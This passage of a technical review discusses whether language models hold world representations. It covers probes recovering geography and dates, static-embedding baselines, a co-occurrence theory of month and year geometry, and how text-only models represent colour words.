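|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Two clusters | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Circle | 0.37 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A person could work out a good map from the compass sentences in either condition. GloVe mostly failed when all city pairs were equally common. Across four standard methods, only 2 of 24 maps significantly resembled the original in that condition, compared with 23 of 24 in the other. These methods depended on how often cities appeared together and made little use of the sentences' content. Another method, which stores each sentence and combines them only when computing a word's meaning, recovered the maps in both conditions.

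Text contains geographic information both in how often people mention places together and in what they state about those places. Transformers process whole sentences in order, so they could use both.

### The same probes on static embeddings

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that the earlier research covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They did not try static embeddings on their own lists. Barenholtz (2026) did this in *World Properties without World Models* for the worldwide places and the historical figures, using the same kind of probe and the same split between training and test names.

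The simplest version averages the vectors of the words in a name, such as "Caspian" and "Sea", without passing the name through a network. With three public sets of embeddings (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText), this gave R² values of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Barenholtz's own probes on Llama-2-7B reached 0.87 and 0.78.

Averages of word vectors can't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has one fixed vector for each Wikipedia article. It learns an article's vector from the words around links to the article and from the other articles it is linked with. The next table covers only the names that have such a vector, which are somewhat easier for every method:

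| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, word average | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, word average | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, word average | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
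| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors matched Pythia on coordinates, and their R² for year of death was statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. Such R² values therefore don't prove that a network has computed anything beyond fixed associations.

However, Pythia and the article vectors produce different maps of places despite their similar R² values. Pythia's median error is less than half as large. R² squares the errors, so it depends heavily on the largest ones, whereas the median describes a typical place. Pythia therefore locates most places more precisely, but it must also make more very large errors.

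To see what a probe could be using, Barenholtz looked for words whose GloVe vectors were more similar to those of place names further east, west, north or south. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising", western ones to American universities such as Purdue, and southern ones to "dengue" and "Mozambican". A probe can add up many such associations to get a rough location, even though none of these words is a coordinate.

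### What an R² of 0.9 leaves open

Most of the variation in the coordinates is between countries. Barenholtz built an oracle that is given each place's true country and predicts that country's average position. It gives Marseille and Lille the same coordinates, but its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2's. A predictor can therefore reach an R² of about 0.9 without any information about where places lie within a country.

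The same applies to time. An oracle given the century in which a person died has an R² of 1.00 after rounding. Deaths spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of about 29 years, compared with more than 400 for the whole list, so errors within a century hardly affect the score.

Barenholtz therefore also measured order within countries. He subtracted each country's average from both the true and the predicted positions, then correlated what remained. The oracle scores zero on this measure. For latitude and longitude, Llama-2 scored 0.35 and 0.23, Pythia 0.20 and 0.12, and GloVe 0.06 and 0.05. No representation scored above 0.14 for the order of deaths within a century.

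Replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for its country improved the map, raising R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The differences the probe predicted between places in the same country had added more error than they removed.

These low scores may understate what the activations contain. A probe trained on the whole world reduces its total error mainly by getting countries right, so its training does little to make it use finer details. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from the country, and trained new probes on the rest. These probes could no longer place anything on a world map, but the order they gave places within a country correlated with the true order at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. After he also removed what the static word vectors could predict, the correlations were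 still 0.46 and 0.39. This is good evidence that Llama-2's activations contain geographic detail beyond the country, and that some of this detail is missing from the static word vectors.

### Leaving out a continent

Barenholtz also trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth. Every representation did worse than guessing the average position of the places tested, so all R² values were negative. For latitude and longitude respectively, they were −0.22 and −0.64 with Llama-2, and −0.03 and −0.68 with the article vectors. When the Americas were held out, half of the longitudes predicted from Llama-2 were off by more than 152 degrees, which is nearly the other side of the world.

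Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did much better with countries left out of their training data. A probe can usually estimate a missing country's position from neighbours that are still in the data, but for a missing continent it has to extrapolate to a part of the world where it has no examples.

Testing a linear probe on a region left out of its training is harsh, because Llama-2 could represent places in the Americas accurately relative to one another and the probe could still put them all in the wrong part of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that models locate things relative to reference points at several scales, like a mesh that is finer in some places than in others. If so, a probe could learn to convert a region's reference points into coordinates only from examples in that region. The probe's failure does count against the simpler idea that the model has one direction for latitude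 and one for longitude that work everywhere.

The language models did slightly better with dates. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and held out each in turn. The results were weak for Llama-2 (R² of 0.19) and Pythia (0.11), and R² was below zero for GloVe, Word2Vec and the article vectors.

### How far the baseline settles the question

Articles about neighbouring towns often link to each other, so Wikipedia2Vec learns its static vectors from something close to a list of neighbours. The list of places also came from Wikipedia. Each article vector already belongs to one particular place or person, whereas Llama-2 has to identify the place or person from the name. The match therefore shows that text preserves a lot of geography in a simple form. It doesn't show that Llama-2 lacks a map, and Barenholtz doesn't claim that it does.

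The baseline does weaken Gurnee and Tegmark's inference that accurate probes are evidence of something beyond surface statistics. Fixed associations between words are a clear example of surface statistics, and they produce much of the same accuracy.

Llama-2's typical error is still less than a third of that of the article vectors. Most of this advantage must come from what its later layers compute or retrieve. Combining the words in a name isn't enough, since averaging Llama-2's input embeddings over the tokens of each name gave R² values of only 0.53 and 0.60. The number of activations doesn't explain the advantage either, because cutting them to the 300 most important dimensions lowered R² only to 0.86 and 0.87. The later layers may encode richer associations from much more text, or facts that people have stated outright, such as which river a town is on. The comparison can't separate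 these possibilities because the systems differ in training data, size and architecture. Barenholtz also tested no model above 7 billion weights, so the 70B model may have a larger advantage.

A better test would use places whose location differs from what their associations suggest, as Barenholtz proposes. The Falkland Islands, for example, lie off Argentina, but much of the writing about them uses British names, institutions and spelling. If static vectors put many such places too close to the country they are associated with and a language model did not, these associations could no longer explain the model's success.

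### Newer evidence on places and dates

A probe trained on thousands of examples can learn much of the world's layout from their labels. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used almost no training examples in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*. They studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. For each scale, they took a few pairs of items from opposite ends, such as far north and far south, and added up the differences between the vectors in each pair. They then ranked other items by how closely their vectors pointed in the direction of the sum.

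With only two pairs for each scale, the scores from a Google model correlated with true latitude at 0.80 and with longitude at 0.94. Two pairs hold too little information to locate every country, so the order must already be in the vectors. That order could still have come from word associations. The Statue of Liberty, for example, ended up far from New York, perhaps because it has replicas around the world or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

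To study time, Feuerstein and colleagues used American presidential speeches from 1988 to 2019 and daily news from 2020 to 2025. Their method ordered dates well between its examples but not before or after them. They concluded that the method tracks changes in what people write about, rather than a general scale of time. In preliminary tests, some order remained after they masked years, events and people's names, so the order probably does not come only from explicit dates.

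*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses activations without using coordinate labels. It groups a model's activations for different locations in a city by similarity, and only then colours a map of London or Los Angeles by group. Compact areas on the map would mean that nearby locations have similar activations. Results varied with the model and with how the prompt described a location. With one format, OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced no well-organised areas. Labels can't create compact areas under this method, but the prompts might, because neighbouring locations can share digits or characters when written as codes.

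*Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares models that learned from images alone with models that also learned from text. Linear probes recovered where a photograph was taken much better from the models that had learned from text, and nonlinear probes did not close the gap. This suggests that text adds geographic structure that images alone do not readily provide.

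### Cups above tables

Other studies have looked at the positions of objects in a scene rather than maps. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes recovered the relation almost perfectly. This is weak evidence by itself, because the sentence states the relation and a probe could just detect the word "above".

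If the model represents space consistently, adding the vectors for "above" and "right" should give the vector for "diagonally above and to the right". In the full activations, the sum and the diagonal vector were about 67 degrees apart on average. That shows some agreement, because unrelated directions are nearly at right angles when there are thousands of dimensions. The angle fell to about 6 degrees only after Tehenan and colleagues reduced the activations to three dimensions, chosen to best separate the relations.

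They also pushed the activations towards each relation and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the push in 100% of cases for "above", "below" and "left", 79% for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". The model clearly uses some of these directions. But pushing towards "above" might only make the word "above" more likely. A stronger test would ask a question whose answer is a different word, such as which object is now at the bottom.

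In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 2 2B sentences that placed a British town, for example, "two hundred miles from the city of", and replaced some activations with those from a sentence containing "near the city of". The effect was strongest at the number, in the early layers, and was generally larger for distances of hundreds of miles. These preliminary results concern how the model processes phrases about distance, and provide little evidence about whether it stores the towns on a map.

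### The same cities without any text

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, removed all human text but kept the real geography, using the coordinates of 5,075 cities. Each city got an arbitrary code, such as c_0865. Small transformers learned to answer geometric questions about the codes, including how far apart two cities are and whether two lines between cities cross. The networks never received the coordinates.

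For most of the tasks, linear probes could recover the cities' coordinates from a model trained on that task alone, so a map can form without any writing about places. But the map's shape depended on the task. Training on distances arranged the cities in thread-like structures, angles produced a surface, and compass directions produced separate clusters. The world was the same each time, so these differences came from the training targets Park chose. Probes alone would have missed much of this, because they find only the directions that match latitude and longitude.

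Networks trained on two or three tasks had more similar activations, even when they shared no task. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the world map was visible in the main directions of variation without a probe. If language models behave similarly, the variety of things people write about places could lead them to form a map, but Park's experiments did not include human text.

Park then tested whether the seven-task network used one shared map by adding 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, a group he called Atlantis. He taught the network about these cities mainly through a single task. If all tasks used the same map and the network had put the new cities on it, it should have been able to answer every kind of question about them. Training on angles helped with all the other tasks, but training on distances helped only with distances, even though the network already had a clear map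 of the original cities.

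## Months and years: deriving the shape from word co-occurrence

Park could trace his networks' maps to their sources because he had chosen everything the networks learned from. With ordinary language models, researchers usually find a shape first and explain it afterwards, when several explanations fit. Karkada and colleagues instead derived the expected shapes from how often months and years occur together in Wikipedia, then compared them with those in word embeddings and a language model.

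### Circles, saddles and open curves

Engels and colleagues found their circles without giving the search a list of months. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock, and grouped similar patterns automatically. In GPT-2, one group responded to days of the week, another to months and a third to years of the twentieth century, and each formed a circle in chronological order. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use similar circles to do calendar arithmetic, so the circles are more than a by-product of plotting.

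The plots show principal components. The first principal component of a set of points is the direction along which they vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. In three components, the months form a closed loop shaped like the edge of a Pringle, and the years form an open curve with ripples. A theory of these shapes has to explain why the months form a loop and the years don't, and why both curves bend into extra dimensions.

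### From counts to coordinates

Karkada and colleagues counted how often each pair of words appeared within 16 words of each other in Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. Common words appear near almost everything, so raw counts say little about meaning. They therefore compared each pair's probability, P(i,j), with P(i)P(j), the probability if the two words were independent:

M\*(i,j) = (P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½ × (P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)))

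M\* is 0 when two words occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 when they occur together three times that often. It lies between −2 and 2.

Word2vec makes static embeddings by nudging the vectors of words that occur together towards each other. Karkada and other colleagues had shown in 2025 that this is nearly the same as looking for vectors whose dot products reproduce M\*. That problem has an exact solution in terms of eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a table is a list with one number per word that keeps its proportions when the table multiplies it, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it grows or shrinks. If φ is an eigenvector of length 1, word *i* gets the coordinate

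√λ × φ(i)

An embedding with *d* dimensions keeps the *d* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so anyone who has the table can compute the embedding without training a model.

The theory also assumes what Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry, which means that M\* for two months depends only on how far apart they are. January and February, for example, should have the same value as June and July. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026), by an independent group, tested this on text8, a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. It replaced the value for each pair of months with the average for all pairs the same distance apart. These averages predicted the original values with an R² of 0.87, so the symmetry is approximate but strong.

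### Four seasons

An invented table for the four seasons is small enough to solve by hand. Each season has a value of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with its opposite:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The list (1, 0, −1, 0) contrasts winter with summer. Multiplying it by winter's row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, by spring's row 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, by summer's row −0.8 and by autumn's row 0. The result is the original list multiplied by 0.8, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. Shifting the list by one season gives (0, 1, 0, −1), which must have the same eigenvalue because each row of the table is the previous row shifted by one season. The other two eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 2.2, and (1, −1,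 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.2.

The eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.2 gives every season the same coordinate, so it disappears when the researcher centres the points on their average. The remaining three give these coordinates:

| | Winter–summer (0.8) | Spring–autumn (0.8) | Alternating (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| Summer | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
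| Autumn | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

The first two columns place the seasons a quarter-turn apart on a circle. The third column raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle.

For any table of this form, the two equal eigenvalues are 1 minus the value for opposite seasons. They are larger than the alternating eigenvalue whenever neighbouring seasons have a higher value than opposite ones. The circle is then the main shape, and the exact values affect only its size and how far it bends.

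The two seasonal contrasts are a cosine and a sine wave sampled four times a year. For months, the eigenvectors are also waves, sampled twelve times a year. One pair of waves completes a single cycle per year and places the months on a circle. The next pair completes two cycles and produces the saddle.

How large each wave is depends on how fast co-occurrence falls with distance. Karkada and colleagues found a roughly exponential fall in Wikipedia. For many evenly spaced words, the size of the wave with *n* cycles per year is then proportional to

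√(σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ is larger the more slowly co-occurrence falls. Faster waves are always smaller, which is why the first two components show the simple circle.

On text8, neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart in the plane of the yearly wave, compared with 30 on a perfect circle. In the plane of the twice-yearly wave, they were 66 degrees apart instead of 60. Storan and colleagues rotated each plane to fit the predictions, then compared the months' actual and predicted positions in these four dimensions. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month labels.

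### Why years don't close up

The last year in a series is not next to the first. Suppose that the value for two decades halves with each step between them, so that four decades in a row have values of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 with the first. After centring, the two largest components are:

| | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Decade 1 | −0.63 | 0.38 |
| Decade 2 | −0.32 | −0.38 |
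| Decade 3 | 0.32 | −0.38 |
| Decade 4 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

These points form a U. The first component runs from early to late, and the second separates the ends of the period from its middle. A longer series adds components that oscillate faster, which appear as ripples. These components are again sine and cosine waves, but they no longer have to complete a whole number of cycles between the first year and the last.

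The table also shows how a linear probe can find a date on a curve. The first component alone predicts the position of these four decades with an R² of 0.98. Its steps are slightly uneven, but adding a faster wave can correct them. A sum of slow and fast waves can approximate a straight line as closely as one likes.

Karkada and colleagues proved that, for evenly spaced words whose slow waves are the largest, the best probe's squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/*r* for dates and 1/√*r* for positions on a map, where *r* is the number of components. They checked this on Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020, training each probe on 60 years. The training error fell as predicted. With 60 components, the probes fitted the training years perfectly, and the error on the other years peaked.

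This helps explain why Barenholtz's probes could recover rough positions and dates from static embeddings.

### How much a curve can prove

If two components are waves of different frequencies, plotting one against the other gives a looping figure called a Lissajous curve. Karkada and colleagues predicted such curves and found them in the Wikipedia embeddings of calendar years.

On its own, this is weak confirmation. *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary by Dyer and Kording (2023), points out that principal component analysis picks out particular statistical features of the data, which may not match the explanation that seems most natural. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) notes that the principal components of Brownian motion, a random walk, also trace Lissajous curves. Each step of a random walk starts where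 the last one ended, with no calendar or history involved. Principal component analysis may therefore produce these loops from almost any series in which neighbours resemble each other.

The better evidence is quantitative. The theory uses counts in the corpus to predict the relative sizes and frequencies of the waves, and Karkada and colleagues report that both agree with the embeddings. The theory usually gets the absolute size of the waves wrong. Its simple version assumes that M\* has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the eigenvalues for Wikipedia are negative.

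### The same shapes in a language model

Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with activations from Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is" followed by a month, and "In the year" followed by a year between 1700 and 2020, and took the activations at the last token. The months formed a circle and the years an open curve, much like the predictions. The researchers had estimated the theory's constants from the Wikipedia counts, so the predictions used nothing from Gemma.

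Some of the mismatches are as useful as the agreement because they can be traced to how the designers split text into tokens. Gemma's designers split numbers into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 end in the same tokens, and their activations were more alike than their distance in time would suggest. When the researchers tried US states, the largest component in Gemma mainly distinguished states with two tokens in their name, such as New York, from the others.

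The Wikipedia embeddings had a different irregularity. Their curves for years had kinks around the two world wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the many articles about those wars. People write very differently about 1916 and 1926, even though time passed the same way in both years. The same kinks in a language model would be a good sign that its timeline follows the text.

"May" is a problem for static embeddings because it is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out. In Gemma, "May" was out of place in every layer when the prompt was only the name of the month. With the longer prompt, it moved closer to its place on the circle from layer to layer. Gemma was evidently using the context to distinguish the month from the verb, which a static embedding cannot do.

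### Removing the months from each other's company

The derivation so far uses only the twelve-by-twelve block of M\* that covers pairs of months. In the corpus edit described in the first section, Karkada and colleagues erased that block by setting every entry to 0, as if the months occurred together only by chance. The circle survived. In the new 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the dot products between the months still came close to the erased values.

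Their explanation is a latent variable, a quantity that no one records in the text but that affects many words in it. Here it is the time of year. Suppose that word *i* is most common at time t(i) and that its probability at time *t* is

P(i) × (1 + g(t − t(i)))

where *g* is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. Two words then tend to occur together if they peak at the same time. Averaged over the year, their co-occurrence depends only on the gap between their peaks, so the symmetry that the theory first had to assume now follows from the model.

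The yearly pattern applies to every seasonal word, such as "ski". The eigenvalues for the yearly wave grow in proportion to the number of such words, while the edit changes only 144 entries, so with many seasonal words the edit is too small to move the leading eigenvectors much. In the smaller test, adding ten seasonal words was enough, and the error fell roughly with the square root of the number added. Randomly chosen words helped less.

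The result also depends on compression. An embedding with as many dimensions as words can reproduce the erased entries, but one with 1,000 dimensions has to represent the months through patterns they share with thousands of other words.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show this dependence in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained small networks to pass twelve artificial items, correlated in a cycle like the months, through a small hidden layer and then reconstruct them. With fewer than six hidden units, the network arranged the items in a circle. With six to ten, it paired them as opposites, and with twelve, it gave each item its own direction. The correlations were the same each time, so the layer size, which the designer chooses, determined whether the items formed a circle.

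Prieto and colleagues also trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on data showing which of 10,000 words occurred in passages from Wikipedia. The months formed a circle, and "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with. This result, from a different kind of network, supports the idea of a shared seasonal signal.

These studies showed that the circle survives in static embeddings, but none of them retrained a language model on an edited corpus. If their explanation carries over to language models, a model trained on text in which no two months appear together should still form the circle.

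### Whose symmetry is it?

The circle in static embeddings comes directly from text structure and indirectly from domain structure. The text has this symmetry because the year is a cycle.

The theory alone doesn't show whether a symmetry comes from nature or from human convention. Storan and colleagues extended it to other symmetries and tested it on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Pairs of chords that are related in the same way tend to occur together equally often, whatever note they start on. From this the theory predicts the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of how keys are related, and the main plane of the chord embeddings matched the prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Composers produced that regularity, but the mathematics is the same as for the months.

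The night sky separates the domain from the text more clearly, because the positions of the stars don't depend on what anyone writes. Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich found that large language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere, roughly as they appear in the sky. In text8, how often two of these names occurred together had almost no correlation with how close the objects are in the sky (0.01), mainly because many of the names have other meanings. In four stargazing guides totaling only 131,000 words, the correlations were 0.22 to 0.45. Embeddings made from the guides placed 39 objects with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 to their true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions.

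So the layout of the sky gets into embeddings through the few books organised by it, not through the much larger amount of general text. But Storan and colleagues chose the four guides from 24 astronomy books by this same correlation, so the match between the embeddings and the sky is partly a result of that choice. At their threshold, about one book in twenty would pass by luck.

The activations of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, matched the sky much better, at 0.92. Storan and colleagues estimate from simulations that 32 to 64 times as much text like the guides would close the gap. A large model may well have been trained on that much, but its training data probably also included star catalogues that state the coordinates directly.

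### From fixed vectors to changing activations

The proofs cover static embeddings, whereas a language model recomputes its activations at every layer. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, argue that co-occurrence therefore cannot be the whole account. They studied attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information between tokens. For the 1,000 most common tokens, they measured how much attention each one gives to every other on average, and used this to predict each token's average activation layer by layer. They then repeated the prediction with co-occurrence counts in place of the measured attention, and again with no context at all. The scores are cosine similarities with the true averages:

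| Prediction based on | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured attention | 0.907 | 0.830 |
| Co-occurrence | 0.834 | 0.724 |
| No context | 0.797 | 0.686 |

Using co-occurrence improved the predictions about a third as much as using measured attention did in GPT-2, and about a quarter as much in Gemma-2. In Qwen-3-14B, the calculation with co-occurrence was numerically unstable. All these predictions used the trained models' own weights, which may already reflect co-occurrence in the training text. The comparison therefore shows that co-occurrence counts are a poor substitute for what attention does while the model runs, but it doesn't show how much co-occurrence shaped the model during training.

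Adler and colleagues also replaced the attention in Pythia models with averages that ignore word order. For about the first hundred training steps, this made no difference to how well the models predicted text, even though they were improving quickly. After that, the difference grew. If models first learn which words go together and only later how to use their order, it is less surprising that a theory of static embeddings fits a transformer.

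The theory also describes only the positions of words, not the curve between them. When Karkada and colleagues treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates filled in the loop. English has no words for points between Monday and Tuesday, and Gupta and colleagues found the stretches between days empty in ordinary web text. They also pushed the activation for a day along the ring in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but pushing the activation in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

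Karkada and colleagues listed one more gap, the geometry of hierarchies such as owl, bird and animal. Two of them, Nava and Wyart, have since addressed it in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026). They used WordNet, a database that links each word to the more general term above it, and found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between two words. Solving the resulting table gives directions that split the tree from the top down. For living things, one direction separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The same order appeared in word embeddings and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to choose its output words. The main tests used small, perfectly regular trees of words with only one meaning among the candidates, and real vocabularies are rarely that regular.

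## Colour words in models that never saw colour

Nava and Wyart could recover a hierarchy of living things because people often write about which things belong together. People seldom write about how alike two colours look, which they learn by seeing them. Yet models trained only on text arrange colour words partly by how alike the colours look to people. Researchers disagree about whether this means the models have captured something about the world or only something about the people who wrote the text.

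### A map of how colours look

Comparing a model with human vision requires a measure of how different two colours look. Most researchers use CIELAB, which describes each colour by its lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. Its designers spaced the colours so that equal distances correspond roughly to equal differences in appearance. Under controlled conditions, the smallest difference people can notice is a distance of about 2.3.

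CIELAB describes human vision rather than light. The wavelengths of light form a line, with violet at one end and red at the other, but people see violet and red as fairly similar, so perceived hues form a wheel. For colour, domain structure therefore means the relations among colours as people see them, which depend on human eyes and brains but not on what anyone writes.

### Eighteen colour words

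Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared CIELAB with three language models trained only on text: BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They used an earlier study in which 51 Americans had named each of 330 Munsell colour samples. From the study's 122 names, they kept the 18 most common, including "red", "turquoise" and "maroon", and placed each in CIELAB at the average position of the samples given that name.

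The models received each colour word alone, in random sentences from the web, or in fixed sentences such as "the skirt is red". The fixed sentences differed only in the colour word, so "red" and "black" could not differ merely because they appeared in sentences about different things.

For RSA, they converted the CIELAB distance *d* between two colours into a similarity:

similarity = e^(−0.001 × d²)

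Colours 10 units apart have a similarity of 0.90, those 30 apart 0.41 and those 60 apart 0.03. Greater distances hardly change the similarity, which fits the idea that colours beyond a certain distance look completely different. Abdou and colleagues compared these similarities with the models' using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that tends to give lower values than the correlations in earlier sections. A τ of 0.25 means that, given two pairs of colours, the model and CIELAB agree on which pair is more alike about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

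They also trained a linear map to predict CIELAB coordinates. They scored it by selectivity, which here means the drop in R² when the coordinates are shuffled among the samples.

| Source of the word vectors | RSA, best layer | RSA, average layer | Linear map, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence within three words | 0.17 | – | 0.71 |
| fastText (static embeddings) | 0.23 | – | 0.72 |
| BERT, random sentences | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
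| BERT, fixed sentences | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA, random sentences | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| ELECTRA, fixed sentences | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.78 |

All the RSA scores in the table's "best layer" column are significantly above zero, and shuffling the colours removed the effect. Text alone therefore preserves part of the layout of colours. The RSA scores give little support to Abdou and colleagues' further conclusion that large language models capture this layout markedly better than simple word statistics do. fastText scored about as well as the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA, and better than their average layers.

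The linear map's higher scores may come largely from how people named the samples. Abdou and colleagues represented each sample by averaging the vectors of its names, weighted by how many people had used each one. Neighbouring samples have similar mixtures of names, so a linear map could probably learn where they lie from the mixtures alone, even if the 18 word vectors were random. Shuffling the coordinates also breaks the link between these mixtures and the samples' positions, so the control cannot rule out this explanation. Replacing the word vectors with random ones would be a better control.

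Larger models matched CIELAB better. With fixed sentences, the best layer's RSA score rose from 0.08 in the smallest version of BERT to 0.24 in the largest. The average over layers also rose, from 0.04 to 0.19, so the improvement can't come only from larger versions having more layers to choose from.

### Signs of the text

The models' representations matched CIELAB better for warm colours such as yellow, orange and red than for greens and blues. Edward Gibson and others found in 2017 that people communicate warm colours more efficiently in many languages. They attributed this to what people need to talk about, since important objects tend to have warm colours and backgrounds tend to have cool ones. Abdou and colleagues suspect that this difference reaches the models through text. As a partial test, they calculated how hard it would be for a listener to identify each sample from its name.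 The linear map did slightly worse on the harder samples, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.17.

They also examined how people use each word in a large collection of web text. Words that occur in more fixed collocations, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched CIELAB less well. Words that appear in more varied grammatical roles, or more often directly before a noun they describe, matched it better. Sentences that state a colour outright, such as "The banana is yellow", made no detectable difference.

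These results are tentative because they cover only 18 words, but they suggest that text structure affects how well a model places a colour. Names such as "Red Army" change how the word "red" is used in text, but not how the colour looks.

### Newer models and longer descriptions

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, tested five newer text-only models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on thousands of descriptions of known colours, some plain ("dark green") and others figurative ("garden's darkest night"). They measured how closely the models' representations matched CIELAB using centred kernel alignment, where 1 is a perfect match. In samples of 122 plain English descriptions, each model's best layer scored between 0.20 and 0.26, and its final layer between 0.08 and 0.17.

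In the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the match was best at layer 0, the input embeddings, so processing context in later layers did not improve it.

Descriptions that contained a basic colour term, such as "bright red", reached 0.31 to 0.41, while others, such as "dull teal", reached only 0.07 to 0.10. Loyola and colleagues think language preserves perceptual structure mainly when it uses basic colour terms, but shared words may explain part of the difference. Each description's vector was the average of its tokens' vectors, so "dark green" and "light green" have similar vectors partly because both contain "green". The two colours also look similar, so the shared word improves the match. A word-count baseline would show how much of the match comes from shared words.

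They also compared descriptions of the same colours in ten languages. Agreement between languages was 0.60 to 0.71 at layer 0 of the text-only models and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. They concluded that the models learn a geometry of colour language that is partly universal but only weakly grounded in perception. The gap between the two kinds of agreement is hard to judge because this measure tends to give higher scores for small samples, and some languages had only a few hundred descriptions.

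### The case for convergence

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give a much more ambitious interpretation of such matches in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. In their view, images and text are two records of the same events, so a network that learns enough from either has to model those events.

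"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. The more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

Their mathematical argument resembles the co-occurrence theory of months and years. Some training methods produce vectors whose dot products reproduce, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of two observations:

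PMI(a, b) = log(P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)))

Suppose red and orange each appear in 10% of scenes and together in 3%. Their PMI is log(0.03 / 0.01), or about 1.1. If every scene had exactly one description that named all its colours, the words "red" and "orange" would have the same probabilities and therefore the same PMI. A network trained on the scenes and one trained on the descriptions would then learn the same geometry without sharing any data.

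Huh and colleagues tested this idea on colour. They computed one layout from how often colours occur together in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They computed others from language models, using roughly the same method as Abdou and colleagues. All the layouts resembled CIELAB. The one from photographs is the strongest evidence for their view, because it was computed without any text about colour.

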